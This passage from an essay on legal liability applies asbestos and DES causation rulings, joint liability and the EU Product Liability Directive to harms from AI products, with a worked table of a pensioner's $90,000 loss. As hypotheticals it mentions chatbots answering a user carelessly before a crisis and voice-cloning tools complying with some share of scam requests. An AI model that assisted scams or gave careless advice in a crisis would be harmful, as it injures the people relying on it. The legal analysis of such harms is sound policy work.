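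In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), Britain's highest court held that workers with mesothelioma who could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it needed to show only that an employer had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. Four years later the same court limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, so victims lost money whenever a former employer had gone out of business. Within months Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma. It made every responsible employer liable for the whole amount and left it to recover the others' shares from them.

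American courts developed several answers to related problems:

- When two hunters fired towards a third and only one could have hit his eye, California's Supreme Court held in 1948 that each had to prove that the shot was not his. If neither could, both were liable.
- When women fell ill because their mothers had taken a drug called DES, they often couldn't identify the manufacturer. The same court ruled in 1980 that companies representing a substantial share of the market should pay in proportion to their sales.
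- In 1997 it held that an asbestos victim need only show that a company's product was a substantial factor in increasing the risk of the cancer.

The rule for the hunters fits a user who talked to two chatbots before a crisis, if both answered carelessly. The rule for DES seems to fit the pensioner with the cloned voice only in part. The DES pills were practically identical, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the danger it created, but voice-cloning tools differ in their safeguards. If Alpha has 60% of the market and its tool complies with 1% of scam requests, while Gamma has 10% and complies with 20%, Gamma creates more than three times as much risk, assuming that scammers try the tools in proportion to sales. Each company's share of liability should therefore follow its measured risk, and the tests that a non-aggravation constraint requires would supply the figures.

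Suppose that the pensioner lost $90,000 and that a court sets the three companies' shares of the risk at 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Rule | Alpha pays | Beta pays | Gamma pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shares of the risk | $54,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| Shares, if Gamma is bankrupt | $54,000 | $27,000 | $0 | $81,000 |
| Joint liability, if Gamma is bankrupt | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $90,000 |

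Under joint liability, an injured person can collect the full sum from one liable company, which then has to recover the other companies' shares from them. If a careless company can't pay, its liable competitors bear the loss instead of the injured person.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful, so a victim doesn't have to find out what the engineers knew. But the victim still has to prove that the product caused the harm. Strict liability alone would therefore leave the first row of the table at zero, and it helps the pensioner only when combined with one of the other rules.

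Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, liability is strict, and when several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A court may also presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is likely. That should help someone injured by a chatbot's advice, but probably not someone who cannot name any product.

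Joint liability can be unfair to careful companies. If Alpha has excellent safeguards and Gamma has almost none, the pensioner's lawyers will still pursue Alpha, because it has the money. Alpha might respond by pressing for stricter rules on Gamma, which would be useful, or by leaving the voice market to Gamma, which would make things worse.

The asbestos cases suggest a way to limit this. Every employer in *Fairchild* had wrongfully exposed its workers, and the court relaxed the test only for employers at fault. A law could likewise restrict shared liability to companies whose products exceeded their tolerance at the time. A company could avoid liability by producing test results that showed it had stayed within the limit, which would give it a good reason to keep its old versions and records. A victim injured by a product within its tolerance would get nothing, and would have to rely on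 ordinary product liability law or a fund like the one for vaccines.
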